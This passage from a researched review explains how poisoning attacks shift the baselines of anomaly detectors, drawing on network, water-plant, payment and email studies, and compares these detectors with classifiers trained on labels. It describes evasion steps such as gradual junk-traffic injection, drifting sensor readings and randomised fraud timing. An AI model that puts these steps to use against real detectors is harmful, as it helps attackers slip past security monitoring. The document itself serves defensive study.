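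D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 from the simpler formula. The cap takes little work to run because the operator only has to monitor false alarms, though someone has to judge which alarms are false.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a real web server and 20 known ways of breaking into one. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would have had to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. Simulations closely matched these predictions. For an attack with a threshold of 15.2%, poisoning worked with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Few attackers could supply 15% of the requests to a busy website. But when the attacker controlled all the new data, replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-request baseline was enough.

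A baseline that relearns its own spread loses most of this protection. In the card example, a thief who makes 5% of the payments, all just under the limit, can raise that limit from €85 to about €104. If he makes more than 10% of them, the limit rises indefinitely. With a threshold of k standard deviations, this happens when his share of payments exceeds 1/(1 + k²), so a looser threshold makes the detector easier to poison as well as to evade.

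### Teaching a network detector to expect the flood

Many baselines describe how features vary together, which a single centre can't capture. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the data vary most. On a computer network, each direction is a pattern of links whose traffic rises and falls together. A PCA detector keeps the strongest patterns as its model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit them.

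Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested poisoning on such a detector, using traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector kept four patterns and relearned them from a week of measurements taken every five minutes. The simulated attacker controlled one node and wanted to hide a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target. During the week before the flood, the attacker sent widely varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route. When the detector relearned, one of its patterns tilted towards that route, and the later flood looked like part of the normal variation.

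On clean data the detector missed 4% of the floods. Junk that raised the traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the share of floods it missed, and a 10% increase raised that share to 24%. The most effective method added the most junk when the node's traffic was already high. This takes some knowledge of the node's traffic, which an attacker who controls the node would have. Keeping more than four patterns did not protect the detector.

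An attacker with more time can use what Rubinstein and colleagues call the boiling frog strategy, adding a little junk traffic at first and more each week. The detector has already learned the previous week's amount, so each increase looks only slightly unusual. With traffic growing by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed replacing ordinary PCA with a robust version. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with a large variance, and a few extreme values can dominate variance because it depends on squared distances. ANTIDOTE instead measures spread by the median distance from the median. For example, traffic readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median distance from the median of 1. If an attacker raises the last reading to 40, the standard deviation rises to 12.2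 but the median distance stays at 1. The group reported that the robust detector resisted the poisoning and had a significantly lower false positive rate than ordinary PCA on poisoned data. The median stops helping if an attacker supplies more than half of the readings, because the attacker can then move it.

### Autoencoders in a water plant

Neural networks might be harder to mislead than PCA. In tests on network intrusions, Madani and Vlajic (2018) found in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* that contaminated training data harmed an autoencoder less than it harmed PCA.

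Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison an autoencoder using recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore that logs 51 sensors and machine states every second. The attacker controls one sensor and might, for example, report a low water level in a full tank so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. Before the attack, he feeds the detector readings that drift step by step from the true values towards the false ones, and the detector retrains on every reading that raises no alarm.

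The attacker knew everything about the detector but could not hide any of the ten relevant attacks in the recordings at full strength. Weakened versions of four attacks got through at first. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these. The fourth was so mild that it passed without any poisoning, and halving the detection threshold stopped it. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the attacks were hard to hide because physical laws tie the readings together, so a false water level contradicts the flow into the tank. They also suggest that the network's small size made it hard to change one prediction without spoiling others.

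Later the same year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, December 2020) contradicted this conclusion, reporting that the same two methods of generating poison could hide most of seven SWaT attacks. The simpler method, which interpolates between normal readings and the attack, hid all seven from a detector that processed two consecutive readings at a time, and six from detectors that processed ten or more. This time the researchers recreated the attacks by altering normal recordings, because nobody knew the true readings during the original attacks. This gave the attacker a realistic starting point, which may explain part of the difference in results.

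In most tests, though, the attacker had to supply long stretches of false readings, often more than the detector's original training data. A lower threshold and longer sequences made poisoning harder, as did running two detectors side by side and raising an alarm when either one detected an anomaly. In a test on artificial signals, it took 8 poisoned sequences to fool a detector with a short memory, 5 to fool one with a longer memory, and 62 to fool both together.

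Unlike a real plant, the plant recordings also could not react to the false readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a simulated chemical plant whose controls respond to sensor readings. Those responses can make the poison easier to detect and the attack less effective, and the study describes poisoning such a system as a challenge.

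### Eleven detectors with attacks in their training data

A baseline can also go wrong by accident, when records of past attacks remain in the archive of normal activity. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026) measured the effect of such contamination on 11 anomaly detectors, again with SWaT data. They added attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data, chosen either at random or by their closeness to the average normal record. In a third test they added random noise to some of the normal records.

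| Type of detector | F1 score on clean data | Largest drop in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Three that compare each record with its nearest neighbours | 0.85–0.88 | 0.648–0.674 |
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 0.88 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder that reads single records | 0.87 | 0.302 |
| Distance from clusters | 0.75 | 0.182 |
| Distance from a robustly estimated centre | 0.73 | 0.126 |
| Support vector machine that draws a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.068 |
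| PCA | 0.81 | 0.045 |
| Histogram of each feature | 0.77 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.73 | 0.000 |

The detectors that scored best on clean data generally lost the most under poisoning. When randomly chosen attack records equal to just 1% of the normal data were added, the scores of the three neighbour-based detectors fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40, and the sequence autoencoder's fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Records close to the average did less damage in small amounts, but at 10% they also sharply lowered the scores of the neighbour-based detectors. Random noise had little effect at the one strength tested.

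A neighbour-based detector fails quickly because it judges each record by the few training records most like it. If some of those come from the same attack, the attack looks normal, however much clean data the training set contains. SWaT probably exaggerates this weakness. The plant logs a record every second, and for these detectors Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so planted records could come from just before or after a test record. A 1% share of planted records was about 2,770 records from only 36 attacks, or about 77 seconds of each on average. A new attack would have fewer similar records in the training data.

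The isolation forest lost nothing to poisoning, but it missed 42% of the attack records even after clean training, and PCA missed 31%. Ozbek and colleagues set every detector's threshold on a clean validation set with labelled attacks, which an operator who chose anomaly detection for lack of labels wouldn't have. They tested only one plant, and none of the injected records was optimised to do damage.

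### Why PCA passed one test and failed another

Poisoning barely affected PCA in the water plant, although a little junk traffic was enough to mislead it on Abilene. This is probably because PCA responds to variance concentrated in a single direction. Suppose the weakest pattern the detector keeps has a variance of 4, and the attacker's direction, which it does not keep, has a variance of 1. If 1% of the training points lie 20 units out along that direction, they add about 0.01 × 20² = 4. The direction now has a variance of about 5 and replaces the weakest pattern. If the same points are spread evenly over ten directions, each direction gains only about 0.4 and the detector keeps the same patterns.

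Records from 36 attacks mostly resemble the second case, while junk traffic sent along one chosen route resembles the first. Ozbek and colleagues also averaged over all the attacks, which can hide a complete failure to detect one of them, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues measured the chance of hiding the flood that the attacker had prepared for. Low sensitivity to accidental contamination is therefore weak evidence that a detector can resist someone who is preparing a particular attack.

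### From networks and plants to email and payments

The moving-centre arithmetic applies to any baseline that averages past events, including a customer's usual payment. An attacker can supply a larger share of the events when the baseline covers a single customer. A thief would need to make millions of payments to account for 10% of a large bank's traffic, but four extra payments would exceed 10% of the monthly record of a cardholder who usually makes 30.

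Poisoning a payment baseline is harder than feeding a sensor false water levels, however, because each planted payment takes real money from an account whose owner may notice and complain. If the bank then removes the disputed payments from the record, the baseline moves back. An email baseline is easier to poison because the recipient of a harmless message has little reason to report it.

Some email baselines also lack a limit on attackers found in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, where genuine events pull the baseline back. An impostor who writes ahead of time to build up a history in the Berkeley detector keeps that history, however much genuine mail the real colleague sends. Physical laws do not link the features of an email the way they link a tank's water level to its inflow. The weakness of neighbour-based detectors would probably affect the detection of phishing built from shared kits,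 where one unnoticed campaign in the record could make the next look familiar.

An attacker who poisons a shared model of normal behaviour can affect everyone who uses it. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes this problem for a model that uses records from many computers to learn which programs normally start which others. The company's remedy is to run anomaly detection on each computer's contribution and discard suspicious ones before merging the rest. An attacker could pass this check by keeping his contributions ordinary enough, as clustered poison passes the filters that protect classifiers.

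Few studies have tested this directly on email or payments. The closest is the simulated attack on an Italian bank, in which the researchers never used an autoencoder as the only detector. No published experiment seems to have measured how many phishing emails get through after an attacker gradually poisons a baseline.

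## Detection rates and false alarms with and without labels

A detector that learns only normal behaviour may find fewer attacks than a classifier, even when nobody tampers with the data. Operators must weigh that loss against any protection from poisoning. Several studies have measured the loss by running both kinds of detector on the same data.

### Known attacks and new ones

In *Learning intrusion detection* (2005), Laskov, Düssel and colleagues compared seven classifiers with four anomaly detectors on a standard collection of network connections. They drew samples of 2,000 connections, 5% of them attacks, and averaged the results over 30 runs. One test used only kinds of attack that appeared in the training data, while the other included 17 kinds that did not, among them a worm.

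On familiar attacks, the classifiers clearly beat the anomaly detectors, and a decision tree caught 95% with a false positive rate of 1%. On new attacks, the classifiers all did much worse and fell to about the level of the anomaly detectors. The anomaly detectors' results hardly changed, because those detectors had not trained on any attacks.

Laskov and colleagues concluded that anomaly detectors are the clear favourites where new attacks are likely, since they don't need laborious labelling. But in their experiment, anomaly detectors only tied with supervised detectors on new attacks and did worse on familiar ones, so their advantage is less labelling work rather than better accuracy. The researchers also used some labelled validation data to choose the anomaly detectors' settings.

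### Card fraud

Researchers often use a public dataset of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, including 492 frauds. In *A Comparison Study of Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Niu, Wang and Yang (2019) tested six classifiers and four anomaly detectors on it. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. Guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier, XGBoost, reached 0.989, and the best anomaly detector, a type of neural network, reached 0.961.

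Niu and colleagues described the classifiers as slightly better, but the gap looks larger when counted in payments. At 0.989, the average fraud has 1.1% of legitimate payments ranked above it, which is about 3,100 in this data set. At 0.961, about 11,100 are ranked above it. Neither figure shows how many frauds would be among the first hundred alerts.

The area under the precision-recall curve comes closer to that. It is roughly the average precision as the operator lowers the threshold until the detector has caught every fraud. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 30 methods on 57 data sets, reports both measures for the same card payments. In the results below, the classifiers had labels for half the frauds in the training data. The other half stayed in without labels, much like frauds that nobody reported.

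| Detector | Labels used | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | None | 90.4% | 21.7% |
| SOD, which looks for oddities in subsets of the features | None | 95.0% | 31.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | None | 90.6% | 47.6% |
| XGBoost | Half the frauds | 87.4% | 51.6% |
| XGBoost with anomaly scores as extra features (XGBOD) | Half the frauds | 89.9% | 55.5% |
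| CatBoost, another method based on decision trees | Half the frauds | 93.6% | 62.0% |

SOD has a higher ROC area than CatBoost but half the precision-recall area. The one-class support vector machine had the lowest ROC area of the ten models that Niu and colleagues tested, yet in *ADBench* it had the highest precision-recall area of the 14 methods that don't use labels. Ranking methods by ROC area alone can therefore mislead an operator whose staff review only the top-ranked cases.

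Labels can help even before training, by showing which features matter. In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) studied card payments from an unnamed financial institution that already had a system for detecting known kinds of fraud. They used the fraud labels to choose among more than 400 features and found that three to five were generally enough. An operator without labels would have to choose the features by judgement.

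### How few labelled attacks are enough

Semi-supervised methods usually learn from a few labelled attacks and a large amount of unlabelled data. In *ADBench*, most of these methods beat the best method without labels when just 1% of the attacks were labelled, while most ordinary classifiers needed labels for 10%. GANomaly, a semi-supervised method that learns only what normal data look like, did worse than the methods that used labelled attacks.

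The benchmark includes Spambase, the email collection that Paudice and colleagues used to test data sanitization. Thirteen anomaly detectors produced a result on it. The best had an ROC area of 70%, and three did worse than guessing. With labels for about a dozen spam messages, DevNet, a semi-supervised neural network, reached 84%. With half the spam labelled, CatBoost reached 98%. Spam makes up 40% of the collection, so it is hardly an anomaly there, but the same is true of any mail stream with a lot of spam.

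In the card payment data, labelling 1% of the training frauds gave only about three labelled examples. With so few, none of the 16 methods that used labels matched the ROC area of the best method that used none. This suggests that the number of labelled attacks matters more than their share.

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, tested 14 detectors on simulated factory data. Their training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, the best detectors used no labels and compared each case with its nearest neighbours. At around 30 to 50 faulty examples, methods that used labels improved greatly.

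Adding more healthy examples made little difference in most of these tests, which weakens the argument that plentiful normal data can make up for scarce examples of attacks. The simulation had only two or ten features, though, and a baseline for every employee of a large firm may need far more data. Wheat and colleagues also scattered the faults all around the normal data, so a few labelled faults were little help in predicting where the next would appear. Phishing sites built from the same kit are much more alike, so a classifier might learn to recognise them from fewer examples.

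The Berkeley lab had fewer than ten known attacks in almost four years, well below the number at which labels began to help in the simulation. A large mail provider has far more than that number of known ordinary phishing attacks, but may have fewer for a new kind of attack.

Labels can also be less useful when attacks have little in common. *ADBench* tested four types of artificial anomalies, and for three of them the best method without labels beat most methods that used some labels. Labels helped most with anomalies that formed clusters, as messages from one phishing campaign do. But the best method without labels depended on the type of anomaly, and an operator with no known attacks may not know which type to expect.

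### What a firm's analysts would have to check

Suppose a firm receives a million messages a day, ten of which are targeted attacks. If a detector catches all ten and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 1% of its alarms are real.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
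| 0.016% | 160 | 6% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, 1,010 alerts take 84 hours, a full working day for ten or eleven people. At the Berkeley lab's speed of two seconds for an easy alert, the same alerts would take 34 minutes, but even the lab set a limit of ten alerts a day. A firm with the same limit would need a false positive rate of at most about 0.001%.

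Laskov and colleagues tested a decision tree that caught 95% of familiar attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, this firm would get 10,000 false alarms a day. Detectors trained without labels have the same problem, so the better detector is whichever ranks the ten attacks above nearly all the harmless messages.

### Unusual but harmless

An anomaly detector ranks an attack below every harmless message that is more unusual. If a system receives a million messages a day, including ten attacks, and one harmless message in 10,000 is more unusual than the attacks, about 100 harmless messages a day will rank above the attacks. More training data can't solve this, because those messages really are unusual.

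Anomaly detection can miss attacks that look ordinary. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) explains that anomaly detection for insurance relies on fraudulent claims being exaggerated or unrealistic, but many fraudsters carefully hide their claims among ordinary ones. It concludes that "not all fraud cases are anomalies and not all anomalies are fraud", and notes that earlier studies often found unsupervised methods weaker than classifiers.

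Features that measure what an attack requires narrow the gap, as they did with cloud mining at Google. Cordeiro and colleagues started from the idea that fraudsters often repeat the same action many times, sometimes with tiny amounts that attract no attention. They describe each card by four numbers:

- the number of payments
- the number of different amounts
- the median amount
- the number of different time gaps between consecutive payments

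A card that makes 100 payments exactly five seconds apart has only one distinct time gap, whereas 100 ordinary purchases have many. Analysts plot each card's number of payments against its number of distinct gaps and flag the outliers. One flagged card had made 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 to a single small merchant and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered these payments honest, but confirmed the fraud after a review. The method found three new patterns of behaviour, and the institution's experts judged two of them fraudulent or highly suspicious.

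All three patterns depend on regular time gaps, so a fraudster could probably avoid detection by adding random delays, which takes almost no effort. Features therefore protect a detector only to the extent that they are hard for attackers to change, and this applies to classifiers as well.

### Classifiers that use a baseline

Many systems combine the two approaches by giving a classifier features drawn from a baseline, as the card-fraud system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues does. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system for email, BEC-Guard, which the security company Barracuda Networks has run since 2017.

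Business email compromise means impersonating an employee, often the chief executive, usually to get a colleague to transfer money. About 60% of the 3,000 attacks in one sample contained no link, so the Berkeley detector could not have caught them. Barracuda wanted to quarantine such messages without analysts, and aimed for less than one false positive per million messages. That is less than one a day in a firm where 10,000 people each receive 100 emails a day.

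Cidon and colleagues rejected unsupervised learning because fewer than one in 50,000 emails was an attack of this kind. They expected a clustering method to find common groups, such as marketing mail, and to raise many false alarms. Instead they trained on more than 7,000 labelled attacks from 1,500 organisations, in two stages:

1. The impersonation classifier looks at a message's sender and recipient details. Its features come partly from the firm's own past mail, such as how often this name and address have appeared together.
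2. Two content classifiers examine only the messages that the first stage flagged. One reads the text for phrases such as "urgent response", and the other checks how popular and how old the linked websites are.

The researchers tested the system on half of a set of 200 million emails from several hundred organisations.

| | Precision | False positive rate | Known attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
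| Impersonation classifier alone | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 | 100% |
| Both stages | 98.2% | 1 in 5.3 million | 96.9% |

The precision figures imply that the first stage wrongly flagged about 16,000 of the 100 million test emails and the second stage reduced this to about 38. That would be one false alarm in 2.7 million emails, about twice the published rate but still well within Barracuda's goal. For the firm with a million messages a day, the first stage alone would raise about 160 false alarms daily, and both stages together one every two or three days.

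The researchers found attacks by searching for emails that fitted their assumptions about impersonation, so the detection rates cover only those attacks. In five organisations that had reported missed attacks, the system caught 60 attacks in a month and missed five. Some of the missed attacks impersonated a job title or an outsider instead of an employee, which the system was not designed to detect.

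The first stage caught every known attack, so the content classifiers let through all the known attacks that the full system missed in the main test. One asked for gift card information, which no attack in the training data had done. Using labels removed more than 99% of the false alarms here, but it also made the system miss this new kind of attack, which the comparison with past mail had flagged.

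### Which poisoning routes the mixtures leave open

An impostor could evade BEC-Guard in the same way as the Berkeley detector, by first sending harmless emails from a false address to build up a history. Cidon and colleagues expect this to take hundreds of emails, and had never seen an attacker use the same address to impersonate an employee more than 20 times. They suggest adding artificial training examples in which impostors have longer histories, though this would lower precision somewhat.

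Attackers could also poison the labels, because the content classifiers learn from mistakes that customers report. Barracuda's staff check these reports by hand before retraining, partly to stop poisoning. A false label that got past them would affect every customer, since all firms share the same classifiers. A message is quarantined only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to corrupt just one.

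Even companies that advertise behavioural detection use labels. Abnormal AI emphasises its baselines for each customer, but Shiebler (2023), in *An Abnormal Approach to Machine Learning*, a post on the company's site, says that the performance of the company's models depends on the signals and "the labels they're trained with". According to Shiebler, every email processed also helps refine the models, so anyone who can email a customer can slightly influence what the models learn.

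XGBOD, the method in the card-fraud table, combines the two approaches differently, by giving the scores of several anomaly detectors to XGBoost as extra features. On the card payments, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 51.6% to 55.5%, although CatBoost did better without such scores. The hybrid in the simulated bank attacks similarly combined a random forest with an autoencoder. An undetected fraud can damage both parts of such a system, because the classifier trains on it with the label "legitimate" and the anomaly detectors also learn from it. A false report changes the classifier but not the anomaly scores.

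Other designs put the anomaly detector first. *Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering* (2025) filters the data with an isolation forest, then uses a support vector machine that needs few labels. The system reached an F1 score of 0.773 with 5% of the data labelled, 0.817 with 10% and 0.827 with 20%. With so few labels, people can check each one more easily, but any false label they miss has more effect on the classifier. If the isolation forest passes an attack as normal, the support vector machine may never examine it.

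Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2013) argued for starting with an anomaly detector and using labels to improve it, instead of starting with a classifier and adding unlabelled data. Such a detector should still flag new kinds of attack, because its model of normal behaviour doesn't depend on examples of them. Attackers can poison both the record of normal behaviour and the labels, but false labels alone have less influence than in an ordinary classifier.

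Hand-written rules can be added to any of these designs. In healthcare fraud, *CleverCatch* (2025) reports growing support for systems that combine rules, anomaly detection and neural networks. No amount of poisoning changes a rule that requires a phone call before the first large transfer to a new account. Rules that make exceptions are riskier. BEC-Guard has a list of services, such as LinkedIn, that legitimately send mail in employees' names, and an attacker could open a profile in an employee's name and write from there. Cidon and colleagues had never seen anyone do this.

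### The same planted data against both kinds

A fair comparison of how poisoning affects detectors trained with and without labels would let the attacker plant the same number of events through the same channel, and would allow each detector the same number of alerts. *ADBench* offers only a partial comparison because it tested accidental errors instead of attacks and corrupted the data differently for each kind of detector.

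With 5% of labels wrong, the median ROC area fell by 1.9% for classifiers and 1.5% for semi-supervised methods. Methods that use no labels were unaffected. Repeating each attack six times in the data lowered the median by 16.4% for methods without labels but did not lower it for classifiers.

The repeated attacks resemble a poisoned baseline, in which an attack looks normal because it has happened often. But the classifiers were given the correct label for every copy, whereas an undetected fraud would enter the training data as legitimate. Also, in a data set with 5% attacks, six copies of each raise the share to 24%, which few attackers could manage. The results show that repeated attacks are a problem specific to detectors without labels, but they do not show that such detectors are eight times as easy to poison.

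Simple models give a rough idea of what equal poisoning budgets would do. Suppose an attacker gets ten events into the training data, passed off as legitimate and all placed to help the same planned attack.

| Detector | Effect of the ten events |
|---|---|
| Classifier with 400 spam and 20 legitimate loan offers | The score falls from 95% to 93%, and a filter with a 90% threshold still blocks the offers |
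| Anomaly detector that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest normal event | The attack now has ten close neighbours and passes |
| Anomaly detector that measures the distance from a moving average of about 1,000 events | The average moves by about 1% of the radius, and the attack still stands out |

The 400 labelled attacks protect the classifier because they outweigh the planted events, while the neighbour-based detector has no known attacks to offset them. But if the detector keeps events that raise an alarm out of its training data, the attacker has to approach the planned attack in small steps, which takes more than ten events. The classifier can do worse than the detector on a new kind of attack, because without similar examples it may miss the attack even if no data has been poisoned.

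The simulated attacks on the Italian bank were closer to a fair test because the same kinds of fraudsters attacked all six detection systems, but every system used labels.
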